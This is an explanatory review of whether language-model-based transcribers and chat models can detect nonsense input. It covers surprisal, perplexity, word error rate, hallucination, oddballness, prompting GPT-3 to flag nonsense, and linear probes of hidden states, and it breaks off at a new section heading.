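# Can language models tell when their input makes no sense? Coherence, confidence and the transcription of nonsense

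## Background: what a transcriber does and what can be wrong with its input

Automatic transcription turns a recording of speech, or a picture of a page, into text. Speech recognition and optical character recognition (OCR) developed separately, but many current systems for both end in a language model that writes the transcript piece by piece. The model's output is usually fluent, and it can be fluent even when the recording was silent or the page was garbled. Someone who sees only the transcript then has no hint that anything was wrong.

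### From next-token probabilities to a transcript

A language model takes the text so far and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of .44, "the" .33, "your" .15 and "that" .08. The system picks one token, for instance by drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and computes a new distribution for the next position. After "all", "the" has a probability of .77 and "of" .02. Repeating this step produces text of any length.

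A model's next-token probabilities add up to 1 at every position, whatever came before. Given a page of gibberish, the model still ranks some token highest, because no part of the calculation represents "none of these fits". Designers can add special tokens for stopping or for marking that there was nothing to transcribe, but these are also vocabulary entries and compete with ordinary words for probability.

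A speech recogniser puts an encoder in front of this generator. Whisper, the recogniser that Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, introduced at OpenAI, works on 30-second segments of audio. It first computes a spectrogram, which records how strong the sound is in each of 80 frequency bands, every 10 milliseconds. The encoder, a stack of neural network layers, condenses this into a sequence of vectors, one for every 20 milliseconds. The decoder then writes the transcript token by token. At each step it weighs the audio vectors by their relevance to the token it is about to produce, and mixes them into its computation. Radford and colleagues call this decoder an "audio-conditional language model", and Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Automatic Speech Recognition*, another chapter of the textbook, write out the condition:

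$$p(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid X)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1},X)$$

Here $X$ is the encoded audio and the $y_i$ are the tokens of the transcript. Each token depends on the sound and the words already written. The formula does not specify how much each of these counts; the model learns that in training. When the sound carries little information, the model has mostly the words already written to rely on.

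Page readers follow the same plan. A vision-language model joins an image encoder to a language model, and *LightOnOCR* (Taghadouini, Cavaillès and Aubertin, 2026) describes a compact one built only for transcription. Its vision encoder turns small patches of the page image into vectors. A small network called a projector merges each two-by-two block of patches and maps the result into the space where the language model represents its tokens. The decoder receives these visual vectors as context and writes the text of the page after them. Its starting weights came from Qwen3, a general language model. Some of the newest speech recognisers also use an existing language model as their decoder. The *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* (2026), from a team at Alibaba, describes an audio encoder that feeds a large language model through an adapter.

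A borrowed decoder comes with a language prior, an expectation about which words are likely that does not depend on the audio or image being transcribed. *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a speaker who says "I will be back soonish", which sounds much like "I will be bassoon dish". The prior helps a recogniser choose correctly, because the first phrase is more probable. But if a speaker really did say "bassoon dish", the recogniser may well write "back soonish" anyway. Older OCR programs such as Tesseract recognise text character by character, and *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (Lee, Ak and colleagues, 2026) describes them as having essentially no prior of this kind.

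### Surprisal, perplexity and word error rate

The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives it in its context:

$$s(y_i) = -\log p(y_i \mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})$$

Surprisal goes back to Claude Shannon's information theory of 1948. With natural logarithms, "all" after "So long and thanks for" has a surprisal of 0.82, and "that", which has a probability of .08, has a surprisal of 2.53. A token the model was certain of would have a surprisal of zero. Tokens are often only parts of words, so *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments* (2026) cautions that the surprisal of a whole word depends on how one combines the surprisals of its tokens. This matters for garbled text because a misspelled word tends to break into more tokens than the original word.

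Entropy, a related measure, is calculated before the next token appears. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) defines it as the average surprisal over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. If the four words in the textbook example were the only candidates, the entropy after "for" would be about 1.21. Entropy is high when no token is clearly more probable than the others, whereas high surprisal means that the token that did appear had a low probability.

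Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal per token in a text. Jurafsky and Martin explain it with a toy language of three words, "red", "green" and "blue", and the text "red red red red blue". A model that gives every word a probability of one third has a perplexity of exactly 3 on this text, equivalent to choosing among three equally likely words each time. A second model gives "red" a probability of .8 and the other two .1 each. It assigns the text a probability of $.8^4 \times .1 = .04096$, so its perplexity is $.04096^{-1/5} = 1.89$. The text is the same in both cases, so perplexity measures the fit between a text and a particular model. Because perplexity is an average, one unlikely word in a long text can have little effect on it. Under the second model, a run of a hundred reds has a perplexity of 1.25, and swapping one red for a blue raises it only to 1.28.

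Neither figure needs a correct answer to compare with. Word error rate (WER), the standard score for speech recognisers, does. It aligns the transcript with a reference that a person has prepared and counts the changes that separate the two:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{\text{substitutions} + \text{deletions} + \text{insertions}}{\text{words in the reference}}$$

In Jurafsky and Martin's worked example, a telephone caller mentions having left a portable phone upstairs, and the recogniser's version includes the words "portable form of stores". The alignment shows six substitutions, three insertions and one deletion against a 13-word reference, so the word error rate (WER) is 10/13, or 76.9%. The rate can exceed 100% because insertions add errors without lengthening the reference. For a silent recording, the reference has no words and the formula divides by zero. WER also counts all differences equally,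 and Radford and colleagues complain that it penalises harmless differences of style along with real mistakes. If a speaker talks nonsense and the recogniser transcribes it exactly, the WER is 0%.

### What can be wrong with the input

Input can be faulty in several ways, and it helps to order them by how much of the input one has to take in to notice the fault.

At one end, the input contains no signal, as with a blank page or a recording of an empty room. Next is a degraded signal, where noise, blur or a stain has removed part of the evidence. A person can often tell which part is missing without understanding any of the rest.

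Garbled spelling is different because every character may be legible. Lee and colleagues make test pages by garbling words in several ways. Shuffling the inner letters turns "standard" into "sdanartd", swapping letters for ones of similar shape gives "stsndord", and replacing every letter at random gives "xkpmewqi". A reader can easily recover the original word from the first two but cannot recover it from the third.

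Real words can also be combined in ways that make no sense. The crudest form is word salad, like the scrambled sentence in Jurafsky and Martin that begins "on guys all I of notice sidewalk". A subtler form is grammatical, like Noam Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", so neither a spelling checker nor a grammar checker would flag it.

The input can also be a question with a senseless premise. "How many corners does Tuesday have?" is a well-formed English question, but a day cannot have corners. A question that rests on a factual mistake, such as the wrong year for a battle, is different because the listener can correct the mistake and answer the intended question.

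Finally, a text can contradict itself. A medical note may state on its first page that the patient has never smoked and on its third that the patient gave up smoking in 2019. Each sentence is plausible on its own, so checking sentences one at a time will not reveal the contradiction.

The garbled, meaningless and contradictory texts lack coherence, meaning that there is no consistent way to interpret all their parts together in context. The definition includes context because a string of unrelated words makes no sense as a letter to a friend but is appropriate as the word list for a hearing test.

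### Support and sense

A transcript can be judged on whether it makes sense and on whether the input supports it. Support, or grounding, is the degree to which the audio or image determines the text. The two properties are easy to confuse because they go together in everyday use. People mostly say things that make sense, so a senseless transcript usually means a bad transcription. But a transcript can have either property without the other, which gives four cases.

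| | The text makes sense | The text makes no sense |
|---|---|---|
| **The input supports it** | An ordinary sentence, correctly transcribed | A nonsense poem read aloud and copied word for word |
| **The input does not support it** | An invented sentence over silence | A run of repeated syllables that nobody uttered |

Supported nonsense includes Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky", but also more ordinary cases, such as a dictated password or the speech of a patient with some kinds of aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. A transcript that tidied up the patient's disordered words would be worthless to the doctor, who needs them as evidence.

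Hallucination in transcription usually means unsupported sense, which is fluent output that the input does not support. Speech recognisers are known to produce it over silence, but it can also replace real speech. *Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition* (Frieske and Shi, 2024) gives an example in which the speaker reads a line about a Captain Lake who no longer looks like a London dandy, and the recogniser outputs a short scene in which an Aunt Rachel talks to somebody called Annabel. The output reads like a passage from a novel. It has 34 words and shares none with the 12-word reference, so the WER is 283%, but only someone who has the reference can calculate that.

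Garbled text that the audio doesn't support at least looks wrong. The same paper gives an example in which a transcriber turned a recording of the two words "indeed ah" into "indeed" in the middle of a long string of "ay ay ay".

Suppose a developer adds a check that reads the finished transcript and blocks anything that makes no sense. It correctly blocks the string of "ay", but it is wrong in both cases where sense and support disagree. It blocks the poem, the password and the patient's speech, which were transcribed correctly, and it lets through the scene with Aunt Rachel, which makes sense but isn't supported by the input.

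A check on support would correctly judge faithfulness in all four cases. It is harder to build than a check on sense, which needs only the text, because it has to reassess the sound or image. Support also comes in degrees. A slurred recording may fit "back soonish" and "bassoon dish" about equally well, and the transcriber then chooses between them using its prior. Even a perfect support check would not tell readers that the original was nonsense, which they may want to know.

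Text given directly to a chat assistant, by contrast, is not transcribed first, so the only question left about the input is whether it makes sense.

### Complete, reproduce or flag

A system given bad input can silently complete or repair it, reproduce it unchanged, or flag it, which means stating explicitly that some or all of it is garbled, meaningless or missing.

Lee and colleagues distinguish two kinds of silent repair. One fills a gap where the evidence is missing, as when a blot covers half a word. The other overrides evidence that is legible but improbable, as when the page has "prbolem" and the transcript has "problem". The second kind is rewriting, and it is more troubling for anyone who needs an exact copy, because the right answer was on the page. Repair is acceptable when the user asks for it. The recogniser in the *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* has a switch for this.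 With the switch off, it aims for a verbatim record. With it on, it drops fillers and stutters and keeps only the corrected version when speakers correct themselves. But when a transcript is supposed to be literal, a rewritten word is a change nobody requested, and readers can't tell from the transcript that it was made.

Lee and colleagues expect legal documents, medical records and historical manuscripts to call for reproduction. But a faithful copy of nonsense looks just like a transcription error. Human transcribers have long used notes to avoid this confusion. They write "sic" to show that odd wording is in the original, and so is supported even if it makes no sense, and "inaudible" where the recording doesn't support any wording.

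Automatic systems have some equivalent of "inaudible", mostly for input with nothing to transcribe. Radford and colleagues trained Whisper to output a special no-speech token for segments that contain no speech. Taghadouini and colleagues added blank pages to their training data, partly to discourage hallucination, with the empty string as the correct transcript. Larger models had written the raw transcripts, some of which contained a stock message that the page was empty, and the clean-up replaced these messages with the empty string. An empty transcript is accurate for a blank page, but a reader would get the same output if the program had failed.

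A chat assistant has the same options with the question about Tuesday's corners. It can accept the premise and supply a number, or it can point out that days have no corners. It could also abstain, that is, decline to answer because the input does not allow an answer. A system that flags or abstains too readily will reject rare surnames, dialect and verse along with actual nonsense. Abstaining on usable input is known as over-refusal.

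## Why an improbable sentence is not the same as a meaningless one

Surprisal and perplexity need nothing but a text and a language model, so they are the cheapest candidates for a nonsense detector. A developer could compute how probable the input is and flag it whenever the figure falls below some threshold. The argument against doing this runs:

1. Training rewards a language model for predicting the text that people write.
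2. The probability of a string therefore reflects everything that affects how likely people are to write it, such as its length, the frequency of its words, its style and topic, and the plausibility of what it describes.
3. Some sensible strings are therefore less probable than some senseless ones, and no single threshold separates the two groups.

### What goes into a probability

A language model is trained to predict the next token of a text. Training adjusts the model to lower the surprisal of the token that came next, whether or not the text makes sense. People write song lyrics, jokes, fantasy novels and typing errors as well as sober prose, so a good predictor has to leave some probability for all of them. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, point out that we should not want a model to give ungrammatical sentences a probability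 of zero, because models in use have to handle the ungrammatical things people say.

Probability still carries some information about sense. Most writing makes sense, so a model can lower its surprisal by learning what sensible sentences are like. The argument depends only on sense being one of several influences on probability.

Length is the easiest influence to see. The probability of a string is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so every extra token shrinks it. A sensible sentence of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.1, has a probability of $10^{-20}$. A nonsense string of five tokens, each with a probability of 0.001, has a probability of $10^{-15}$, which makes it a hundred thousand times more probable than the sentence. Averaging over tokens, as perplexity does, corrects this particular fault, giving the sentence a surprisal of 2.3 nats per token and the nonsense 6.9.

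Averaging does nothing about what the sentence describes. Hu and colleagues separate this influence from grammar with a simple model of how text comes about. A writer has a message $m$ in mind and either expresses it grammatically ($g=1$) or makes a slip ($g=0$). The probability of a string $s$ is then a sum over all the messages that could have led to it:

$$P(s)=\sum_{m}\sum_{g\in\{0,1\}}P(s\mid m,g)\,P(g\mid m)\,P(m)$$

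Suppose a writer slips with a small probability $\epsilon$ and can do so in $K$ different ways. With some simplifying assumptions, the correct sentence for a message $m$ with probability $P(m)$ has a probability of about $(1-\epsilon)P(m)$, and a version with one slip has about $(1-\epsilon)(\epsilon/K)P(m)$. A slip therefore makes a string less probable by a factor of $K/\epsilon$. If one sentence in a hundred contains a slip and there are a hundred possible slips, the factor is 10,000. Messages can easily differ in probability by more than that, and when they do, a correct sentence about the rarer subject is less probable than a botched sentence about the more common one.

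Hu and colleagues found that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge", presumably because people mostly write about one moon.

The plausibility of a sentence's message is a nuisance to a linguist studying grammar. It is more relevant to someone looking for nonsense, but an implausible message can still be meaningful. For example, "A plumber in Reykjavik has taught eleven geese to queue" describes a very improbable event but makes perfect sense.

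To see how badly a threshold does, Hu and colleagues pooled the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences from five English collections and scored them all with GPT-2 and the much larger Llama-3-70B. They measured the separation by AUROC, which here is the chance that a random grammatical sentence scores above a random ungrammatical one, so that 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Besides raw probability they tried four corrected scores. One was the average log probability per token. Another, the syntactic log-odds ratio (SLOR), also allows for how common each word is:

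$$\text{SLOR}(s)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big[\log p(w_n\mid w_1,\dots,w_{n-1})-\log p(w_n)\big]$$

The last term is the log of the word's overall frequency, so the score doesn't penalize a sentence merely for containing a rare word like "bassoon". These two scores did best, but no score reached an AUROC above 0.75, which means the wrong sentence scored higher in at least a quarter of such comparisons. The test measured grammar. A nonsense detector might do better or worse, but it would have the same problem with differences in length, word frequency and topic.

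A surprisal threshold can also miss nonsense that is easy to predict. Černý, Kvapilíková and Cinková (2026), describing *Glitter*, a tool for displaying surprisal in administrative documents, observe that some kinds of text are highly predictable for language models but incomprehensible to human readers. Difficult official prose usually means something to somebody, so it is not quite probable nonsense. Repetition is a clearer example. A speech recogniser stuck on "ay ay ay" produces text as easy to predict as the textbook's long run of "reds".

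### Comparing two near-identical sentences

The most serious objection to the argument is that one can compare two sentences instead of using a threshold. If the sentences form what linguists call a minimal pair, they differ in only one respect. Their length, style and topic are then nearly the same, and $P(m)$ cancels out in the formula above. This works fairly well for grammar. The two models that separated the pooled sentences poorly gave the grammatical sentence in a pair the higher probability about 80% of the time.

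Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, applied the method to meaning, using sets of sentences that differ in one critical word. In one set, "The cure for the disease was discovered by the" is followed by "doctor", "patient", "guest", "medication" or "stamp". The first three endings describe possible events and the last two impossible ones, since medications and stamps can't discover anything. The words also differ in how closely they relate to the rest of the sentence, with "medication" more closely related to cures and diseases than "guest" is. They compared the probabilities that 35 models gave to the members of each pair, using 154 English pairs and 57 Mandarin pairs for each comparison.

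When the possible word was also the typical one, as with "doctor" against "stamp", the models generally preferred it. Their accuracy fell when the possible word was unusual, and fell further when the impossible word was related to the context. In the hardest comparison, "guest" against "medication", every model performed at or below chance. In another pair of this kind, a car receives a parking ticket from an explorer or a brake, and models tend to prefer the brake.

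Michaelov and colleagues repeated the English tests with ten versions of a model called Pythia, ranging from 14 million to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), at 20 points in their training. The models improved on the easier comparisons as training went on. On the hardest, they never rose above chance, whatever their size, and the larger ones, if anything, got worse.

A minimal pair removes confounds in the words the two sentences share, but not in the word that differs. In a regression over all the English pairs, Michaelov and colleagues found that the critical word's frequency mattered, as did its relatedness and typicality. They tested only one kind of failure, in which a lifeless thing has a role that needs a living one, and their models are smaller than the best ones now in use. Still, the result shows that testing with tightly matched pairs can lead to systematically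 wrong conclusions about meaning.

There is also a practical difficulty, because a detector receives a single string with no sensible version to compare it with. It could ask a model for the nearest sensible sentence, which might work for "sdanartd" or a misplaced verb ending, where the intended wording is close. In Hu and colleagues' account, an ungrammatical string gets its most likely message from the grammatical sentences close to it. Word salad and random letters have no such sentences close to them, so the method fails on the input that most needs flagging.

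### Oddballness: comparing a token with its rivals

The probability of any particular deal in bridge is 1 in $5.36\times10^{28}$, yet nobody at the table is amazed by the cards. Every other deal was just as improbable, and one of them had to happen. Graliński, Staruch and Jurkiewicz (2024), in *Oddballness*, use this example to argue that a low probability does not by itself make an event strange. It also matters whether something much more probable could have happened instead. Their measure adds up how far each more probable rival is ahead of the outcome that occurred:

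$$\xi(p_i)=\sum_j \max(0,\;p_j-p_i)$$

A token with a probability of 0.01 has a surprisal of 4.61, but its oddballness depends on the probabilities of the other tokens. If it is one of 100 equally likely options, no other token is more probable, so every term is zero and so is its oddballness. If a single other token has a probability of 0.99, the oddballness is $0.99-0.01=0.98$, close to the maximum of 1.

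Both situations occur in ordinary text. When the text describes a small village, thousands of names could follow "I was born in", each of them improbable. Between "I was born in New" and "City", anything except "York" is odd. Oddballness is also a matter of degree. If the four continuations of "So long and thanks for" in the earlier textbook example were the only candidates, "the" would have an oddballness of 0.11 and "that" would have 0.68. A token with a probability above one half always scores zero, because no other token can be more probable.

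Graliński and colleagues tested oddballness by using it to find grammatical errors in learners' writing. They scored each method by F0.5, which combines the share of flagged words that are wrong with the share of wrong words that the method flags, giving more weight to the first. On one English collection, the largest version of GPT-2 scored 38.9 out of 100 with a threshold on probability and 40.5 with one on oddballness. Combining GPT-2 with a second model raised these scores to 39.3 and 43.2. With another model, Mistral 7B, oddballness beat probability in all five languages tested, for example by 46.6 to 41.9 in Czech. These gains are modest, and a system trained specifically to find errors reached 72.9 on the English collection, but oddballness works with any language model and needs no training beyond choosing the threshold.

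This score corrects a flaw in surprisal, but it still does not measure meaning. The formula uses only the model's probabilities, so two tokens with the same probability in the same place get the same score even if only one makes sense there. If a speaker really does say "bassoon dish", the score will be high because the model gave "soonish" a much higher probability. And if gibberish leaves the model with many about equally likely continuations, more gibberish can score close to zero, just like the bridge hand.

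### GPT-3 and the "yo be real" prompt

One can also skip the arithmetic and ask a model a nonsensical question to see whether it objects. *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* (Lacker, 2020) did this with GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest language model. GPT-3 was not designed for conversation and only continued the text it received, so Lacker began with five factual questions and their answers, and added new questions at the end.

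GPT-3 answered many sensible questions well, and it answered nonsensical ones in the same tone. It answered that the sun has one eye, that a blade of grass also has one, and that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen. When asked how to "sporgle a morgle", it recommended using a sporgle, and when asked whether it understood these questions, it replied that it did. Lacker concluded that GPT-3 did not quite know how to say that a question was nonsense.

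The prompt is another possible explanation. In Lacker's opening examples, every question was sensible and got an answer, so another answer was the most probable continuation. Nick Cammarata of OpenAI made this point in reply and wrote a different opening, which described an AI that answers normal questions and says "yo be real" to nonsense, and included two examples of nonsense. This made an objection one of the probable continuations. For the question of how many bonks are in a quoit, the token "yo" had a probability of 35.9%. The next most probable token, at 17.5%, led to the answer that a quoit has two bonks.

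Sabeti (2020), in *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*, tested the idea on more questions, using more examples and always taking the most probable token. GPT-3 objected to 14 of 15 nonsense questions. The one it missed was about the volume of a square, a mistake people make too. It accepted 29 of 36 sensible questions, and five of the seven it rejected were unanswerable, such as what Cleopatra had for breakfast on the day she met Julius Caesar.

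GPT-3 did less well than the totals suggest. At first it also rejected a question about how a hard drive works. Sabeti noticed that both of the examples beginning with "How" were nonsense and added two sensible ones, after which GPT-3 stopped rejecting the question. The total counts that question as a success. Sabeti then rewrote several of the nonsense examples as sensible questions, eight in all. GPT-3 rejected six of them, and the totals leave all eight out. The examples had included the jump from Hawaii and a question about where rocks learn to play piano, and GPT-3 now said "yo be real" to "Why does Hawaii have so many rainbows?" and "Where do people learn to play piano?". This suggests that GPT-3 was at least partly detecting a resemblance to the examples rather than nonsense.

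Davis (2022), a computer scientist at New York University, suspected that GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones, and that it caught nonsense because nonsense is unusual. Davis wrote meaningful questions on obscure subjects and allowed a third reply, "I don't know", so that GPT-3 could admit ignorance without calling a question nonsense. It still gave the reply for nonsense, "yo be real", when asked whether there are as many muses as planets, and whether any Dutch landscape paintings hang within a mile of a hot dog stand. It replied "I don't know" to many easy questions, including whether Homer quoted the Gettysburg Address in the *Iliad*.

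Davis judged GPT-3 better than chance at telling the three kinds of question apart but unreliable, and warned that the sample was very small. The sample also contained hardly any real nonsense, so it can show false alarms but gives little evidence of how much nonsense GPT-3 would have caught. In both sets of tests, the prompt included a warning that some questions would be nonsense, an advantage the model would not have in ordinary use. GPT-3 is several generations old, and the best current models object to such questions far more often, but Davis's suspicion applies to any detector that relies on probability.

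### Ungrammatical, odd, impossible and inconceivable

If a model confuses the unusual with the meaningless, the confusion should show up in its surprisal. Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, kept most of a sentence fixed and varied what was wrong with its ending. One set starts with "John was craving a glass of" and continues in five ways:

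- "cold water", the ordinary version that serves as the baseline
- "cold beer", also ordinary but less frequent
- "cold tears", which is pragmatically odd: tears are drinkable, but hardly anyone craves them
- "cold laptops", which is semantically odd, because nobody can drink a laptop
- "water cold", which breaks the rules of English word order

The team wrote 50 sentences of each type and measured how much more surprising each was than its baseline for eight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They were testing the claim that surprisal reveals a model's knowledge of grammar. If it does, they reasoned, the ungrammatical ending should stand out.

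Surprisal did not single out the ungrammatical sentences. All three faulty endings raised it more than the infrequent one did, so it did reflect that something was wrong. But in seven of the eight models the pragmatically odd sentences were statistically indistinguishable from the ungrammatical ones, and in the eighth they were more surprising. The semantically odd sentences were more surprising than the ungrammatical ones in every model, by an estimated 2.3 to 4.7 units. The values for all the conditions overlapped, including those for faultless sentences. Leivada and colleagues compare using surprisal as a test of grammar to inferring from a diner's grimace that the food is too salty. Surprisal will look like a good test if the sentences differ only in grammaticality.

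The team acknowledges that each category contains only one kind of fault, and that putting the adjective after the noun is normal in Spanish, which multilingual models have also learned. Another limit is that "water cold" consists of two expected words in the wrong order, whereas nothing in the sentence makes "laptops" likely. This difference may partly explain the high surprisal of the semantically odd endings.

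Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) take a more favourable view of probabilities in *Shades of Zero*, and they also tested people. They studied the difference between impossible and inconceivable events. Levitating a feather with one's mind is impossible, but a reader can picture it in a story. Levitating a feather with the number five is inconceivable even in a story, because it is unclear what would count as doing it. They wrote 70 openings, each with a probable, an improbable, an impossible and an inconceivable ending. In one experiment, 149 people sorted the phrases into these categories, with "inconceivable" labelled "nonsense". In another, 50 people rated how likely someone was to do each thing, from 0 to 100.

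| Category | Example: "chilling a drink using..." | Share of trials in which people chose this category | Mean likelihood rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | ice | 96% | 92.2 |
| Improbable | snow | 55% | 45.6 |
| Impossible | fire | 63% | 5.0 |
| Inconceivable | yesterday | 83% | 4.2 |

People could mostly tell impossible phrases from inconceivable ones, although they called 24% of the impossible phrases nonsense and 16% of the inconceivable ones impossible. Yet they rated both kinds about equally likely, and the difference between 5.0 and 4.2 was not statistically significant. People therefore probably don't recognise nonsense by a simple cut-off on how probable the event seems. This is the best evidence for the argument from probability, because it shows that people can tell the two kinds of phrase apart even when they rate them about equally likely.

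Hu, Sosa and Ullman suggest that people may notice a type error. A program that computes square roots accepts 45 but rejects the word "dog", because a word is the wrong kind of thing to have a square root. In the same way, a reader might reject "yesterday" as the wrong kind of thing to chill a drink with, without estimating any probability. They leave open the rival view that inconceivable events are just further down a single scale of probability. People may have finer intuitions about tiny likelihoods than a slider can measure.

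The models separated improbable endings from meaningless ones. The researchers measured the average surprisal per token of each ending in five models from the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families. In every model, mean surprisal rose from probable to improbable, impossible and inconceivable endings, and was highest for a fifth set that made the phrase ungrammatical, like "chilling a drink using onto". Word frequency can't explain this, because the words in the inconceivable endings were more common than those in the others, which should have lowered their surprisal. Counts of word sequences in a collection of 2.6 trillion tokens can't explain it either, because they did not separate the four main categories. So the models had learned something about which events are possible and which phrases make sense, and their output probabilities reflected it.

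Leivada's team and Hu, Sosa and Ullman agree that violations of meaning raise surprisal a lot. They disagree about where grammatical errors belong on the scale, probably because they used different errors. "Onto" is a word of the wrong class and very hard to predict, while "water cold" only swaps two words that fit. Their measures also differed, since Leivada's team added up log probabilities and *Shades of Zero* took an average per token.

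More importantly, the two studies test different things. Hu, Sosa and Ullman found that average surprisal differs between the categories when the opening is the same. Leivada and colleagues found that a sentence's surprisal value doesn't reveal what kind of fault it has, because the values overlap. Both findings can be true, just as men are taller than women on average but a person's sex can't be reliably inferred from a height of 170 centimetres. A nonsense detector has to judge one input at a time, which is harder than finding a difference between averages. Even in *Shades of Zero*, surprisal varied widely among the impossible and inconceivable phrases, although people rated nearly all of them close to zero.

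The clean averages may also depend on the choice of nonsense. Endings like "baking a cake inside a sigh" combine a concrete action with a barely related abstract noun, so poor sense and poor relatedness occur together. Michaelov and colleagues separated the two with their brakes and explorers, and the probabilities then ranked the sentences in the wrong order. (They call a brake that hands out parking tickets impossible, but in the terms of *Shades of Zero* it is closer to inconceivable.) The failure may lie more in the output probabilities than in the model as a whole, since Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Is This Just Fantasy?* that the internal states of models with at least two billion parameters separate these categories at least as well as the probabilities do.

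### Whether a context can rescue the sentence

All these experiments rely on someone being able to say in advance which sentences are nonsense. But Hu, Sosa and Ullman admit that "washing your hair with applause" could work as a metaphor, and they had to tell their participants to take everything literally. If coherence depends on context, there may be no definite answer to whether a sentence on its own is nonsense.

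Olsen and Padó (2026), in *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts*, tested how much supposed nonsense makes sense in a suitable context. They drew 40 sentences at random from each of five collections that other researchers had built as examples of implausible, impossible or meaningless language. Two small models, Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B, wrote short contexts in which the sentences might make sense. Crowdworkers then rated each sentence from 1 ("nonsensical") to 7 ("makes sense"), first alone and then with the context.

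Contexts written by Phi raised the rating 72.7% of the time, and those written by Llama 76.4%. The average rating rose from about 3.9 to about 5.3 with Phi and 5.4 with Llama. By the paper's count, people found 45.5% of the sentences purely nonsensical on their own and 24.5% in context. So people found some sense in more than half of these sentences picked as nonsense, and adding a made-up paragraph helped them find some in nearly half of the rest.

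Both raters gave "The thunderstorm runs the portrait" a 1 in isolation, but context made it meaningful. Llama's context described lightning flashing so that the objects in a portrait seemed to run, and Phi's described a fantasy world in which storms bring objects to life. The rating rose to 6 with either context. For 38 other sentences, including "The posterity conducts the origin" and "Every eggplant wasn't dropping by every mall", neither model wrote a context that helped, though a more capable writer might have succeeded with some of them.

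The exact figures warrant caution. Raters agreed only weakly with one another (Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, was 0.164, where 1 is perfect agreement). Each rater also scored the bare sentence, read a context that argued for it, and was then asked to score it again, which encourages a higher score. But noise alone is unlikely to explain an average rise of about one and a half points.

The two models gave much lower ratings when they rated the sentences themselves. For sentences without a context, Llama's most common score was 1 and Phi's was 2, although both had been able to invent a context for many of the same sentences. Olsen and Padó suggest that alternating between bare sentences and contexts may have prompted people to imagine their own contexts, while nothing prompted the models to do so. A detector that uses a model to judge whether an isolated sentence makes sense is therefore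 likely to reject metaphors and other unusual sentences that people would accept.

Telling the model to look for a context first would reduce these false alarms, but a model that can invent any context will find sense in most nonsense. Some of the contexts that models gave were false. One model explained "Small bush wins no more" as a saying from poker, but Olsen and Padó could find no trace of such phrases online. Others put the sentence in a fantasy, where almost anything can make sense. A system that transcribes a page or a recording has less need to invent a context, because the rest of the page or recording is usually available. For example, a sentence about a thunderstorm and a portrait is easier to judge when the paragraph before it describes a painting.

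## What a model's internal states carry about incoherent and corrupted text

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, has 34 layers, and each hidden state has 2,560 numbers. The model computes its next-token probabilities from the last layer's hidden states. The probability of a text depends on its length, word frequency and topic as well as on whether it makes sense, but a hidden state has enough numbers to represent these properties separately.

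### How a linear probe works

A probe is a small classifier that reads one property off a hidden state. To train one for coherence, researchers collect texts that they have labelled coherent or incoherent, run them through the model, and save the hidden state at one layer and one position, often the last token. A linear probe turns a weighted sum of the numbers in that state into a probability:

$$p(\text{incoherent}) = \sigma(w^{\top}h + b)$$

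Here $h$ is the hidden state, and $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ until the probabilities fit the labels, but does not change the language model.

*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) explains a simpler method, mass-mean probing, which uses the difference between the average states of the two classes as its direction. Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, and the average state was (1, 2) for coherent texts and (3, 1) for incoherent ones. The direction is then (2, −1). A text's score is the dot product of its state and this direction, which here is twice the first number minus the second. The average coherent state scores 0 and the average incoherent state scores 5. A new text with the state (2.5, 1) scores 4, which is closer to the incoherent average.

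Researchers keep probes simple because a large network trained on hidden states might learn to detect incoherence itself, and its success would then be weak evidence about the language model. A linear probe can hardly do that, so a good score suggests that the hidden states already contained information about coherence in an easily readable form.

A probe must be tested on texts that are neither in its training set nor closely related to texts in it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) divides the questions into five groups and tests each group with a probe trained on the other four, so no probe is tested on states from a chain of reasoning it was trained on.

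### What a good probe score shows

A probe's good score shows that a hidden state contains information correlated with the label, but the probe may have learned something narrower than the label. In *Truth is Universal* (2024), a direction that separated true from false statements about cities also worked for statements about scientific facts, but it failed on negated statements. Adding negated statements to the training data fixed this.

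A probe may also depend partly on wording. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes to predict which capabilities a request calls for. With Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the probes got 94% of ordinary requests completely right, but only 60% of requests with misleading surface cues. A classifier that used only the words of the request fell from 83% to 39%. The hidden states therefore contained more than vocabulary, but the 94% figure overstated how well the probes worked. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* proposes a stricter standard, under which a probe for grammar should work on kinds of error it was not trained on and should not respond to properties that merely accompany good grammar.

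Even a probe that passes such tests does not show that the model uses the information, which could be present in the hidden state without affecting the output. To show that the model uses it, researchers have to change the hidden state and see whether the output changes accordingly.

### Anomalies at different depths

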